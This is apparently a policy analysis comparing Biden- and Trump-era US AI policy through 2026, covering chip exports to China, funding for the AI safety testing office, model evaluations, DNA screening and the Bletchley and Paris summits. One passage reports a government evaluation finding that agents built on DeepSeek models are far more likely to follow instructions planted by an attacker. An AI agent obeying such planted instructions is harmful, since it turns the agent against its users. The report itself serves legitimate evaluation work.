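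The best defense of the sales is that they serve dominance even if they hurt in a race. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". If Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's chips and software, they have less reason to pay for a Chinese alternative. Jin and colleagues offer some support for this argument, having tracked how often developers copied the code of projects related to language models. Around major American policy events, the weekly rate rose by 0.143 copies per project for Chinese projects, against 0.012 for American ones. The gap was widest around export controls, which fits the idea that China responds to restrictions by building its own open AI ecosystem.

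But this correlation doesn't show that selling H200s would reverse the trend. Chinese leaders had made technological self-reliance a national priority in earlier five-year plans. Beijing also rationed the imports itself, so it is unlikely to let its companies become dependent on American chips.

Other goals may have mattered more to Trump than the race. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) notes that the easing followed his October 2025 summit with Chinese president Xi Jinping, where they discussed chip purchases. The money was also significant. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in a single quarter of 2026, and a 25% share of that would be $600 million. None of Trump's AI strategy documents lists trade relations with China or revenue for the Treasury as a reason to give up part of the lead, so coding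 those texts could not have revealed either motive.

### Approvals, deliveries and the position now

From December 2025 through May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the export of about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, roughly a quarter of the 3.4 million that exporters had asked to ship (Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026)). An analyst at the research firm Bernstein took this as a sign that officials were not approving everything "willy nilly", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

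The choice of buyers is less reassuring. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD together received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total, and all four are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Commerce cleared some approved buyers' licenses before the Defense Department listed them, so officials did not necessarily ignore a warning in every case. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say that Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals.

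Deliveries lagged behind approvals. In May the records still described the approved chips as not shipped, and on 14 July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The Chinese government was the main obstacle. When the first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, they came under Chinese import licenses, and most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Deliveries in the first half of 2026 are therefore a poor measure of American restraint, because China was largely responsible for keeping them low.

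Nvidia has since stopped shipping these chips to China, despite having permission, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Its newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips still cannot be sold there. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting American computing power in third countries. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licenses for five more countries.

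The November rule points toward rivalry again, but it isn't clear whose rivalry. Commerce said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is an odd thing for a department to volunteer about its own rule and suggests that officials disagreed. Congress had been pushing for months. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill to restrict chip exports, despite White House opposition (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). The committee published the license records three days after the new rule came out. In early December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted that some of the company's chips had ended up in China (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026).

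Biden's chip policy therefore supports the aim of leadership in his documents and shows more rivalry than his 2023 order did. Trump's chip policy contradicts the simplest reading of his race language, which is that nothing should come before winning. It also contradicts the aim of dominance if selling chips to China makes China more capable, but not if it makes China more dependent on the United States. Trump's officials made both arguments within a year.

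### Money and staff for testing

Biden's 2023 order put safety first, but agencies committed far more money to buying AI than Congress gave the office that tested the most powerful models. That office, AISI in the Commerce Department, was small from the start, and the 2024 spending law allowed it up to $10 million. In the same year, agencies committed $355 million to contracts for AI and related services, by Denford and colleagues' count, which was at least 35 times as much.

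That comparison is unfair because Congress controlled the funding and a few dozen specialists can do useful tests for far less than it costs to equip a department with software. Still, it is useful, because the number of safety provisions in Biden's documents can overstate the priority safety received. Many of those provisions asked agencies to do new work with the staff they already had.

Spending on AI contracts rose to $7.2 billion in 2026. Denford and colleagues describe this as an increase of 966%, but their dollar figures imply a twentyfold rise, or about 1,900%. All the contracts together could be worth up to $91.8 billion, of which the Defense Department accounts for $90 billion. The increase in spending is consistent with the emphasis on adoption in Trump's 2025 documents, although it started from plans and contracts that he inherited.

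Trump's first budget request of his second term proposed cutting $325 million from NIST, the agency that houses the testing office. The president chooses what to request, so a request is better evidence of his priorities than an appropriation, which Congress decides. But the proposed cut was to NIST as a whole, and the request criticized the agency's climate work, so it does not show that Trump wanted less AI testing.

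Staff changes are also hard to interpret. AISI's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, but senior officials often leave when the presidency changes hands. The administration kept the office and renamed it CAISI in June. An administration that thought testing was worthless could have closed it with little political risk, since most voters had never heard of it.

### What the testers produced

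AISI signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It then tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its British counterpart, and published both evaluations before the end of the year. The testers assessed whether the models could help with biology and cyberattacks, and how well they could write software and do AI research.

Biden's 2024 memorandum gave the AI Safety Institute until April 2025 to pursue pre-release tests of at least two frontier models. The institute had tested two four months before the deadline, but it had tested Claude before Biden signed the memorandum, so the requirement partly covered work already under way.

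Under Trump, CAISI continued to work with both companies. In 2025 its staff found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, and OpenAI fixed them. In September CAISI released its most prominent publication of the year, an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese rival. It reported that they performed worse than American models, repeated more Chinese government narratives, and were far easier to hijack. On average, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow instructions planted by an attacker as agents built on the American models tested.

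This closely matches the Action Plan, which called for CAISI to examine both American and Chinese models. There is more public evidence for the Chinese models, perhaps because a government can criticize a foreign company freely but needs an American one's cooperation. In May 2026, CAISI extended testing to more American developers through agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The government's evaluations of frontier models were consistent with the plan's commitment, and they mixed safety with rivalry as the plan did.

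### Which deadlines agencies met

In October 2024 the Biden White House said that agencies had completed on time every action due in the first year of the 2023 executive order, more than 100 in all. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had checked 13 of the requirements on managing AI and hiring staff and found that agencies had met them all. This is an unusually good record for an executive order, though the auditors checked administrative tasks, not those on weapons.

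A task could also be counted as "completed" when it had produced only a draft. NIST published draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models on 26 July 2024, 270 days after the order. It issued a second draft in January 2025 and had not finalized the guidance when Biden left office. The rule on regular reporting by AI developers got no further than a proposal. Agencies worked hard on the safety tasks, which supports the high ranking the documents gave to risk, but they finished few of the measures that would have bound companies.

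The deadlines in the 2024 memorandum are a worse test, because most of the work was left to the Trump administration. By April 2025, when AISI was due to advise developers on testing, it still had only its January draft of that guidance. The Energy Department was assigned to test AI models for nuclear risks, but any results would probably be secret. For most of the memorandum, the government's actions therefore don't show whether it followed the written ranking.

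### DNA screening

The Action Plan's firmest proposal on catastrophic risk was to screen DNA orders, so that proposal is the best test of the plan. The White House science office had published Biden's screening framework in April 2024, close to the deadline in his executive order. Federally funded laboratories were to start following the framework a year later.

On 5 May 2025, days after that start date, Trump told the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. He asked for screening that officials could verify, and for enforcement. The Action Plan repeated the aim in July. The deadline fell in early August, but the office had not issued a new framework by the end of the year.

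Laboratories therefore spent the rest of 2025 with an old framework due for replacement and no new one to follow. That contradicts the plan's written emphasis for 2025, because officials weakened an existing safeguard before its stricter successor was ready. The delay is poor evidence that they did not care, since agencies often miss deadlines and this task required them to agree on which sequences are dangerous and how to check a supplier's work. But the government could have kept the old rules in force until the new ones were ready, which suggests that it treated engineered pathogens as less urgent than data center permits.

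### The summits at Bletchley and Paris

The United States and China both signed the declaration at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, in November 2023. Siddiqui and colleagues note that it acknowledged the risk of catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control. Signing was easy for Biden because the declaration was not binding. Accepting China as a partner on safety a year after cutting off its chips was politically harder, and it fits his 2023 order, in which he offered to work with competitors. Vice President Kamala Harris also used the trip to announce the creation of AISI, which would need money and staff.

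At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States refused to sign a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that China and dozens of other countries endorsed. The declaration dealt mostly with access, sustainability and international cooperation, and little of it concerned catastrophic risk. Refusing to sign it was therefore not necessarily a rejection of AI safety, though it can look like one alongside Vance's speech at the summit. Britain, which had organized the Bletchley summit and had its own institute for testing models, also refused to sign, partly because it thought the text did not do enough on national security.

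The refusal therefore matches the Action Plan's hostility to international rules on AI, but it doesn't show how seriously Trump's officials took the risks of weapons or loss of control. The delegation is slightly better evidence on that point, because it reportedly included nobody from AISI. The summit series had begun with a focus on safety, and AISI's staff knew more about testing frontier models than almost anyone else in the government.
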